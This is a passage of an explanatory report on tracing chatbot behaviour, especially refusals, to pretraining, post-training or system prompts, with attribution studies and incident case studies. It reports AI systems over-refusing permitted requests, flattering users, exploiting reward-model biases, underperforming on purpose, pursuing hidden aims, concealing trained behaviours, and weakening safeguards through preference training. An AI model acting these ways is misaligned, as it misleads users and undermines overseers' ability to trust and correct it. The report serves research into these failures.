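A match between features is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained the model. The original Tülu 3 would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 examples that correctly reject false claims, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane, all in response to the same kind of question. The model had apparently learned to reject the question format. Training with fewer of these examples, or adding similar questions with true premises, made it deny facts less often. Removing the larger dataset that contained the 250 examples also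 made the model less likely to contradict users in general.

In another check, Murray and colleagues changed the prompts instead of the training data. One set of maths examples in Tülu 3's data often combined LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, with calls to a calculation program that the finished model can't use. When they added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions, Tülu 3 used the program's commands 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The later reinforcement learning on maths didn't remove this habit.

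A TURF explanation has the form "when the model sees this, it does that", which would be more informative to a deployer than the name of a training stage. If the maker of the news app learned that the word "biased" in an article tended to trigger refusals, it could try a different prompt. Post-training would have caused the refusal, but it wouldn't be a trained refusal because nobody intended it. However, TURF searches only the SFT data. Murray and colleagues have early evidence that RL can weaken or strengthen what the model learned in SFT, so a label based on TURF could overstate or understate SFT's role.

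### Removing the suspected examples

Preference training can undo a refusal that SFT has taught. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri report a case of this in OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests, whether or not they included an instruction about style or format, such as a word limit. After preference training, it often complied when the request included such an instruction, but still refused when it didn't.

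Their method compares directions in the network's internal activity. Write *a*(answer) for the average activity when the SFT model reads an answer. They computed two differences:

behaviour = *a*(answer after preference training) − *a*(answer before it)

example = *a*(preferred answer in the training pair) − *a*(rejected answer)

They averaged the behaviour difference over 150 prompts and ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely each example's difference pointed the same way. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. They then changed the data and repeated the preference training from the SFT model:

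| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove answers written by the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removal didn't hurt the model on tests of maths, instruction-following or excessive refusal, but swapping the answers slightly reduced its maths score. Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model each time, so their results are much stronger evidence of cause than a match. They also found a failure that comparing the base model with the finished one could miss. If the base model also complied, that comparison would suggest that post-training had made no difference, when one part had added a safeguard and the next had weakened it.

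Goodfire has since done similar work on Olmo 3. Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training made the model more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that Goodfire traced part of the change to individual training pairs. The data also made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* notes that the people who built the roughly 260,000 training pairs were trying hard to make good models. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also found that a smaller Olmo 3 model's safety-related values became stronger in SFT and weaker in preference training.

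Other behaviours are much harder to remove. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 SFT examples and studied seven habits, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several attribution methods to find the examples most responsible for each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it less often. Even removing all bold type from the training data didn't change how often the model used it.

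The attribution methods were useful in one test, where Rosser and Lee had mixed harmful financial advice into ordinary conversations. The best method found 97% of the harmful examples, and removing the examples it flagged eliminated the resulting misbehaviour.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of the habits before SFT, as part of various assistant personas. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes instructions and reasoning, and fine-tuning on programming problems alone was enough to bring out most of the habits. Their explanation fits the persona selection model. It also means a search for the examples responsible for a habit can fail because no small set of them exists.

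Refusal was the main exception. The model refused less often when Rosser and Lee removed the examples that the methods had flagged. It didn't refuse after training on programming data alone, but it did when they added flagged examples to that data. These results are encouraging for provenance labels, since refusals are the answers people most want explained. But Rosser and Lee trained only a small add-on to the network, on 1% of the data, and a full commercial training run might produce different results.

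### Tracing abilities to the pretraining corpus

Pretraining data is far too large for most of these methods. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by measuring the influence of groups of documents, because they found the scores for individual documents too noisy to interpret. They sorted Olmo 3's pretraining text into 576 regions, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the influence scores within each region.

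The four tests covered reasoning about social situations, knowledge of social science, and reasoning and knowledge in science and mathematics. The social reasoning test drew on different parts of the corpus from the other three. Its pattern of influence across the regions correlated with theirs at 0.22 at most, while theirs correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The region that helped social reasoning most combined literature with customer support, and it hurt performance on the other three tests.

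To check whether the regions mattered, Matlin and colleagues made the model "unlearn" text from them, then compared the damage with that from unlearning random text on the same topic. Accuracy on the social reasoning test fell 1.60 percentage points more with the targeted text than with the random text. The difference was close to zero on the two knowledge tests, and for science reasoning, unlearning the random text did slightly more harm. In a later revision, they report that targeted unlearning also had selective effects in two other open models, but that the map of useful regions differed by corpus.

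A developer could use such a map to say that an ability depends on certain kinds of pretraining text, but this falls short of explaining a particular answer. The map averages over thousands of test questions, it covers a sample of 5.7 million documents out of more than a billion, and the causal effect is small. None of the four tests concerned refusals.

The study also used about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Goodfire's ranking of OLMo 2's whole preference dataset took 12 hours on a somewhat older type and cost about $30. With current methods, a developer can trace an answer to post-training much more cheaply than to pretraining. But when a search of the post-training data finds nothing, it would be a mistake to default to "pretraining", because the influence of the post-training data may have been too spread out to detect.

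### Who can trace an answer

All these methods require the training data, and the best evidence also requires saved checkpoints and the means to retrain. Ai2 publishes its data, checkpoints and training recipes, which is why researchers keep using the same few models. Most companies that let people download their models don't release the training data, and Willison notes that this makes the data impossible to audit.

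OLMoTrace's code is open, so OpenAI or Anthropic could run it on their own data. Liu expects that closed providers may hesitate to, according to The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*. A likely reason is that the results can expose copyrighted, personal or offensive material in the training data. A provenance label wouldn't have to show any documents. The developer could search the data privately and publish only the stage, pretraining or post-training. It could also train the model to report which data a behaviour came from, as the DebugLM system does. In either case, users and deployers would have to trust the label, because they couldn't search the data themselves.

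## Training models to report where their behaviour comes from

A chatbot that refuses a request can usually give a reason if asked. But ordinary training doesn't teach it where the refusal came from, so the reason may only sound plausible. Several groups have tried to train models to report on themselves more accurately. If this worked for training stages, the model that wrote an answer could also label its provenance, and a service wouldn't need to run a base model alongside it or search trillions of training tokens.

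### One tag for each dataset

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, make the report part of training:

1. The developer gives each training dataset its own tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary.
2. Each training example comes in two versions. In the standard version, the model learns to answer the question as usual. In the debug version, a special key comes before the question and the dataset's tag comes after the answer.
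3. Training lowers a weighted sum of the losses on the two versions.
4. Users of the finished model get normal answers. When the developer puts the key in front of a question, the model answers and then adds a tag.

Mo and colleagues tested this on a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 8 billion parameters. In an instruction stage, the models trained on four datasets, covering invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions and harmful requests. In a reinforcement learning stage, they trained on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security.

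On questions held back from training, the Llama model gave the right tag 95.9% of the time and the Qwen model 95.7%. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier that read only the finished answer scored 98.0% and 98.6%. Even a simple measure of word overlap with the training answers scored 94%, so these datasets were easy to tell apart.

Mo and colleagues turned the medical questions and the misconceptions into multiple-choice questions and told the models to reply with a single letter. The outside methods failed in this format. On the misconceptions, their accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the letter "A" could come from any dataset. DebugLM's accuracy stayed high. Mo and colleagues conclude that the model has learned where its knowledge came from and isn't just recognising a style.

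That comparison was uneven, though, because DebugLM had the question while the outside methods had only the answer letter. A question about chest pain points to the medical dataset whatever form the answer takes, so a classifier that also used the question might have done just as well.

In a further test, the models had to combine facts from two sources in their answers. When they generated ten answers to each question, both correct tags appeared among them more than 99% of the time. The developer can also read the probability of every tag directly, so a provenance label could report two contributions instead of one.

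### What a correct tag shows

None of the tags stands for pretraining, so if the developer used the key and asked for the capital of France, the model would presumably still add one of the five tags. The test also can't show whether a model can tell RL from SFT, because the only RL dataset was the only one about hazardous knowledge. A fairer test would split a single dataset at random between the two stages.

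A correct tag shows that an answer is associated with a dataset, not that the dataset caused it. The Qwen model got 77.1% of the hazardous-knowledge questions right before any of this training and 78.2% afterwards, so it had already been right on at least 70% of the questions it later got right. Yet it always gave these questions the RL dataset's tag. With the invented authors, Qwen's accuracy rose from 8% to 97%, so the dataset did supply the answers, but the tags look equally certain in both cases. Similarly, a refusal to help with a nerve agent might get the tag for harmful requests even if the base model would have refused too.

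The method also has practical drawbacks. On a test of general knowledge, the Llama model's score fell from 58.6% to 52.1%, although ordinary fine-tuning on the same data might have caused some of the drop. The key also slightly changes the wording of answers, so the tag applies to a slightly different text from the one the user read. The developer has to train the model further to add the tags, and Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

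### Describing a model's habits

Introspection adapters cover a wider range of behaviour but don't explain single answers. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a finished Llama model with 70 billion parameters to produce 682 models with known habits, such as playing down fire risks or bringing up tidal pools in any context. They then trained an adapter, a small add-on that fits any of these models, to make each one describe its own habit. Further training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

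The main test used 56 other models whose makers had trained them not to admit their hidden behaviours. An AI investigator using the adapter had ten guesses per model and identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

The adapter was worse at finding underlying causes. One model had learned 52 habits that exploited the biases of a reward model. With the adapter, it described 16 of them but never reported trying to score well with the reward model. A provenance label would need to identify that kind of cause.

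The adapter also tends to produce false reports when a model has none of the habits the adapter was trained on. For example, two models trained to underperform on purpose reported doing so in 33.0% of their responses, but models without that training reported the same in 15.8% of theirs.

Shenoy and colleagues also checked whether it matters when a habit was learned. Models reported two test habits 22% and 26% of the time when the habits were added after the adapter's training, but 8% and 10% of the time when the habits were already in the starting model. A developer who used the base model as the starting point might therefore get more reports of post-training effects than of habits from pretraining. But the developer couldn't infer from a report which stage a habit came from, since models sometimes describe older habits and sometimes report habits they don't have.

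In August 2026, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, extended the idea to changes that nobody had necessarily intended. They took 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how willing each was to comply with harmful requests, compared with the model it came from. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in a given category. The table shows the percentage of correct reports for models that were new to the adapter:

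| | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| A classifier reading internal activity | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| The new adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

The adapter did much better than direct questions, but for Gemma in new categories it barely beat always giving the same answer. On models it had already seen, the classifier did slightly better than the adapter overall in new categories. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores don't establish a clear practical advantage for the adapter, though it can also describe in words what changed.

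A deployer could use such a description after an update to learn, for example, that a new version refuses fewer requests about fraud. The description wouldn't explain why the model refused a particular request.

### Checking a report by removing the influence

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) study whether a model can tell when outside information, such as a user's suggestion, changed a particular answer. They check its report by running the model again without that information.

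Suppose a user asks a trivia question and suggests an answer. The model responds once with the suggestion in the prompt and four times without it. The suggestion counts as influential if the model adopts it the first time but gives the same answer in at most one of the four reruns. It doesn't count if the model never adopts it or gives that answer in at least three reruns. Zhou and colleagues leave out cases where the answer appears in exactly two reruns because they are ambiguous.

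Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model credits information that mattered and how often it doesn't credit information that made no difference. Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

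Their training method, CREDIT, leaves the model's answer alone and corrects only a final line saying what the answer relied on. The table shows how it compared with other approaches on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| | Balanced accuracy of the final statement |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.49 |
| Instructions that explain the removal test | 0.51 |
| Training to acknowledge the suggestion in the reasoning | 0.50 |
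| Training with the correct statements shuffled | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 0.86 |

The shuffled version shows that the gain came from the correct statements, not from practice with the format. Training the reasoning improved it to 0.74 but didn't improve the part that users see.

CREDIT still made mistakes in about one response in six. Its usual mistake was to credit a suggestion when the model would have given the same answer without it. It also hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, which weren't in its training data. This would matter to the news app's maker, who wants to know whether the app's own instructions caused the refusal.

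Zhou and colleagues warn that when the final line names no outside source, users may take this as proof that the model already knew the answer. Even if the model did know it, the line wouldn't show which stage of training the knowledge came from.

### The same check for a training stage

A developer could adapt the removal test to post-training, because it already has the model without post-training. None of these papers tries this, but it might work as follows:

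1. The finished model answers a large set of prompts, and the developer picks out the refusals.
2. The base model, prompted as an assistant with the same instructions and documents, answers each of those prompts four times.
3. If the base model refuses at most once, the correct label is "post-training changed this". If it refuses at least three times, the label is "the base model would probably have refused too".
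4. The developer trains the finished model to add the correct label when it receives a special key.

The resulting but-for label would add only a few tokens to each answer. The developer could check a sample of labels at any time by running the base model again.

The main difficulty is that post-training isn't in the prompt. A model can take account of a suggestion it has just read, but to predict what its base model would do, it would need to have learned how that model behaves. It might learn only which kinds of request base models tend to refuse, and a separate classifier could learn that too.

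The label would also have to stay accurate after later updates to the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) offer some encouragement in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained a Qwen model to say whether its answer would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. In the refusal version, the cue was a system prompt that gave the user a role, such as a teacher or a novelist. The training explanations described an earlier copy of the model, and the model's behaviour drifted away from that copy's during training. When the correct refusal explanation differed between the old and new copies, the model's report matched its current behaviour 63% of the time.

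The reports also followed changes that other post-training caused at the same time, including training on direct refusals. But without a constraint keeping the model's behaviour close to the original, the reports fitted the old copy better than the new one. The result is about cues in the prompt, so it may not apply to a comparison with a base model.

Errors would make the rarer label less reliable than the common one. Suppose post-training accounts for 80 of 100 refusals and the base model would have given the other 20 anyway. With CREDIT's error rate of 14% in each direction, the model would give the label "the base model would probably have refused too" to about 11 of the 80 wrongly and about 17 of the 20 correctly. About 39% of the refusals with that label would therefore be mislabelled, even though the model labelled 86% of all refusals correctly.

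### Whether the model has inside knowledge

Accurate reports don't prove that a model can inspect itself, although these methods are often described as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states rather than merely react to them.

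Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had predicted labels based on their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer.

Singh and colleagues also used open models to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes noticed that a researcher had altered their internal activity. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. Models that could detect internal alterations often mistook these prompts for internal alterations. They couldn't tell the two apart even when "a change to the prompt" was one of the possible answers. The models may have been detecting only that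 something was unusual.

This confusion is a bad sign for provenance labels, which have to distinguish the effects of a deployer's instructions from those of training. But the comparison is only an analogy, because altering a network's activity isn't the same as training it. The models also had no practice at the task, and Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach them to avoid this confusion.

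However, in Guo and colleagues' trained models, internal changes that affected an answer tended to affect the explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89), which suggests that the two share some computation. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding a single fixed vector to a smaller model's activations more than doubled how often it described its habits correctly, so the information was probably already in the model. Neither group claims to have shown introspection in the strong sense.

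It matters more that a provenance label is accurate than that the model produced it by introspection. But if the model's labels are no more accurate than an outside classifier's, the developer has little reason to ask the model, because a classifier is easier to test and the developer can replace it without retraining the chatbot.

### The reasons models give for refusing

Most chatbots have had no such training, and users get only whatever explanation the refusal contains. These explanations vary widely between models. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons for 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason for 92% of its refusals. These figures describe how the models word their refusals and may be weak evidence of why they refuse.

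In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' replies and asked the models whether they had meant to say it. The paper covers 6,767 replies in which models disowned the text. The true explanation was that someone else had written it, but Llama models mostly cited a policy violation, Gemma models a failure of safety protocols, and Qwen models a lack of intent. The models seem to have defaulted to the kind of excuse usual for their family.

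Models can also recognise a good reason to help and still refuse. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. Their reasoning about the rule seems to have had little effect on the decision.

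In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues likewise found that the reason a model gives for refusing can change while the refusal stays. Training data may be part of the explanation. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on the reasons for declining, without a stock refusal sentence, refused fewer harmless requests. This hints that models can learn the stock sentence as a habit, separately from the reason for refusing.

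However, when a model declines to answer and says it doesn't know, that stated reason may be a useful clue to why it declined. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals due to missing knowledge differ inside the network from refusals on safety grounds, and that the models' stated reasons reflect this difference. But the stated reason doesn't identify the training stage, since a model can learn to decline for either reason in pretraining or post-training.

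Asking the model what would have changed its answer isn't reliable either. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models without special training tend to suggest changes so large that they would obviously alter the answer. When they try to name a small change, it often doesn't alter the answer.

Testing the stated reason directly is safer. In the news app's case, the stated reason for the refusal was a passage about a political figure's influence over the Federal Reserve board. The app's maker could delete that passage and request the summary several more times, without any help from Apple. If the model kept refusing, the passage couldn't have been the whole reason.

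## Incident investigations that traced a behaviour to its source

When a chatbot starts behaving oddly for many users at once, its developer can count how often the behaviour occurs, compare versions of the model and search its training records, all of which are better than asking the model why. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published accounts of investigations like this. None of the investigators had provenance labels, so the cases are only indirect evidence about labels. But most of the investigations found a specific cause, so we can ask whether a label on each answer would have helped anyone find it sooner.

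### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI didn't investigate in earnest until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

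Mentions of goblins were concentrated among ChatGPT users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This counted against the explanation that the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, which should have spread the word fairly evenly over ChatGPT's answers.

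Selecting the Nerdy personality added a system prompt that asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. OpenAI considers the prompt part of the explanation, but the published portion doesn't mention creatures. Since mentions of goblins had also become more common from one release to the next, the investigators suspected the training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions.

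OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to analyse answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning (RL). For each task, it compared how the various rewards had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how they had scored answers containing neither word. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, which tended to give the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. If these words had no effect on the reward, the figure would presumably have been about half.

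The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy's answers but not the ones elsewhere, because it applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without that prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both. The habit had apparently spread from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. It could also spread through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

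OpenAI does not describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence is correlational. But the correlations fit together well, and the internet-fashion theory does not explain why the behaviour was concentrated in one personality or why the reward favoured it. The behaviour came from post-training, and nobody had intended it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which made goblins rarer in GPT-5.4's answers, then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them. If GPT-5.5 did learn the habit from SFT examples, an attribution method would correctly identify SFT as the source but miss the reward that had taught an earlier model the habit.

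In November, OpenAI could have said little about whether the new model caused any one mention of a goblin. Mentions rose by 175%, to 2.75 times the earlier level. By the formula for the probability of necessity, at least 1.75/2.75, or 64%, of the mentions after the launch wouldn't have appeared without the new model, provided that people were asking for the same sorts of things as before. For gremlins the minimum is only 34%, so although the increase was easy to measure, attributing a single mention to the new model would have been a guess.

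### A reply in Russian

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic investigated the cause with a tool that translates a network's internal activity into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and the investigation.

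A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the internal activity at one token, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a short description of it. The second copy reads only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and teaches the second to reconstruct better. The score is

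fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activity)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Untrained copies write nonsense, so training begins with text summaries written by another Claude model, which bring the score to 0.3–0.4. RL then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

In one of the faulty conversations, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared in the user's message. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian. They examined five such conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred persistently to the language Claude was about to use and almost never to other foreign languages.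 Claude seemed to be treating the user as someone whose first language wasn't English.

That suggested a mistake in the SFT data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to detect faint signs of a user's native language and reply in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining without them would be a stronger test of cause, but finding them is still evidence because the hypothesis was specific and the search could easily have found nothing.

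The base model would presumably not have answered these messages in Russian, so the correct provenance label would have been "post-training". That label would hardly have surprised Anthropic's engineers. They needed an idea of what to look for in a very large set of dialogues, and the descriptions gave them one, much as TURF supplies a suspicious feature of the request.

The same method can help when it is unclear whether an answer came from the model or from another part of the system. In one safety test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The method's descriptions indicated that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this. A label attributing the answer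 to the code tool would have been wrong, even though the tool's result appeared in the conversation.

### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. The training score depends only on the reconstruction, and a false statement can still help the second copy recover the numbers. The tool may, for example, name a source that a text about Korean history never cites. In the Opus 4.6 version, roughly 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only about a quarter of claims about specific details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other means.

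Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much the descriptions owe to the summaries used at the start. They trained two versions of the tool on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, one from ordinary summaries and one from summaries that another model had deliberately filled with falsehoods:

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before RL | 21% | 0.08% |
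| Plausible claims after RL | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed the internal activity almost equally well, yet over 99% of what the second one wrote was implausible. One likely reason for the similar reconstructions is that both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps the reconstruction a great deal whatever else the description contains. Even with an ordinary start, RL made the descriptions less plausible, but it did remove some irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every starting summary, it disappeared from the descriptions early in training.

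The model was small and trained on little data, and its descriptions were far less accurate than those for Opus 4.6. Still, the result shows that a good reconstruction score can't be taken as a sign that the text is true. The language-switch case is convincing mainly because Anthropic found the faulty examples.

Descriptions can also help when nobody has the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model trained to pursue a hidden aim, which showed up in odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor using the autoencoders identified the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. That is a clear improvement, but the success rate is still poor for a report that would appear under every answer.

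The tool also requires a lot of computation. It writes hundreds of tokens for each token it explains, so explaining every token of a 200-token reply would take tens of thousands. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the tool on every token of a long transcript or to use it for large-scale monitoring during training.

### ChatGPT's flattery

Sometimes a developer can identify the faulty update without being sure what was wrong with it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

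OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

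OpenAI called this an early assessment, and said only that each change "may have played a part". There is strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the behaviour, since the two appeared together. The evidence that the thumbs-up reward in particular contributed is weaker than the evidence for the Nerdy reward's effect, because in that case OpenAI had compared scores on the same tasks. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, also seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases, which suggests that context mattered as well as training.

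Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were easy to dismiss because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried the new version liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy.

Comparing this model with its base model would have helped little, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. The label "post-training" would have applied equally to the balanced answers before the update and the flattering ones after it. The useful comparison was with the previous release, and a label would have helped OpenAI only if it named the update.

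The case also shows why fixing a behaviour doesn't identify its cause. Changing the system prompt reduced flattery that had come from training, just as an instruction in Codex suppressed GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins. Grok 4 had been consulting Elon Musk's opinions on controversial subjects, and The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI first told it not to in the system prompt, while promising a fix to the underlying model. So if the maker of the news app stopped the refusals by rewording its instructions, it still wouldn't know whether the original wording had caused them.

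### Grok's instructions

xAI, Musk's AI company, runs Grok as an account that replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One came from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts.

xAI's explanation was that someone had altered the bot's prompt early that morning, without authorisation, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The change had got around the company's review process, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed it and promised safeguards to stop employees from changing Grok without a review, as described in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide'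 due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

On this account, training played no part, which is believable because the behaviour started suddenly. Intent is harder to classify, because whoever wrote the instruction wanted Grok to answer in a certain way, but xAI says the change violated its policies. Anyone filling in a label with a box for "intended by the developer" would have to decide whether a single employee counts as the developer.

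A worse incident followed on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI described an experiment in which it removed or varied parts of the bot's instructions to see which ones produced the behaviour. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI identified. They told Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. An update to the surrounding software had reactivated these obsolete lines the night before, and they had been live for 16 hours. xAI deleted them, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

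Other people suspected the training. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), from Josh Gottheimer's office, contains a letter in which members of the US Congress asked xAI about changes to Grok's parameters, training data and fine-tuning, and why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases embedded in the model. They noted that Grok kept attributing its new behaviour to "Elon's recent tweaks". That attribution is weak evidence, because Musk had announced an improved Grok days earlier and the bot could have been repeating what people on X were saying.

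xAI replied in August that it had changed none of those things and that the fault lay entirely in the software connecting Grok to X, as Jewish Insider reported. Musk had given a rather different impression in July. In a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise concluded that both Grok's training and the material it collects had probably contributed. She also drew attention to an instruction that xAI had added to the published prompt over the preceding weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

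These accounts are compatible because they explain different things. The three lines can explain why Grok changed on 8 July and not a week earlier, but not why a model told to be blunt and match the tone of a conversation went as far as praising Hitler. xAI's experiment varied the instructions and kept the model the same, so it didn't test the role of training. One way to test that would be to give the same lines and posts to several other chatbots. If most of them stayed civil, Grok's training would also pass the but-for test. The label "system prompt" would have been correct in July, but readers could easily have thought it meant nothing was wrong with the model.

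### What a label on each answer would have added

Suppose that every answer in these five cases had carried a correct label. The investigators would still have had most of their work to do:

| | Correct label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A goblin in a Nerdy answer | System prompt and post-training | The reward that favoured creatures |
| An English question answered in Russian | Post-training | The mismatched training examples |
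| Flattery in April 2025 | Post-training | Which changes in the update were responsible |
| Grok in May 2025 | System prompt | Who changed it, and how they avoided review |
| Grok in July 2025 | System prompt, probably with training | Which lines mattered, and why the model took them so far |

The label would have been most useful to people outside the company. In July, members of Congress were asking about training data while xAI was looking for the faulty lines. With a label, they could have learned within hours that a change in the instructions was involved, though they would have had to take xAI's word for it, as they did anyway. Developers could often identify the stage easily. OpenAI knew which update had caused the flattery but had difficulty separating the changes within it.

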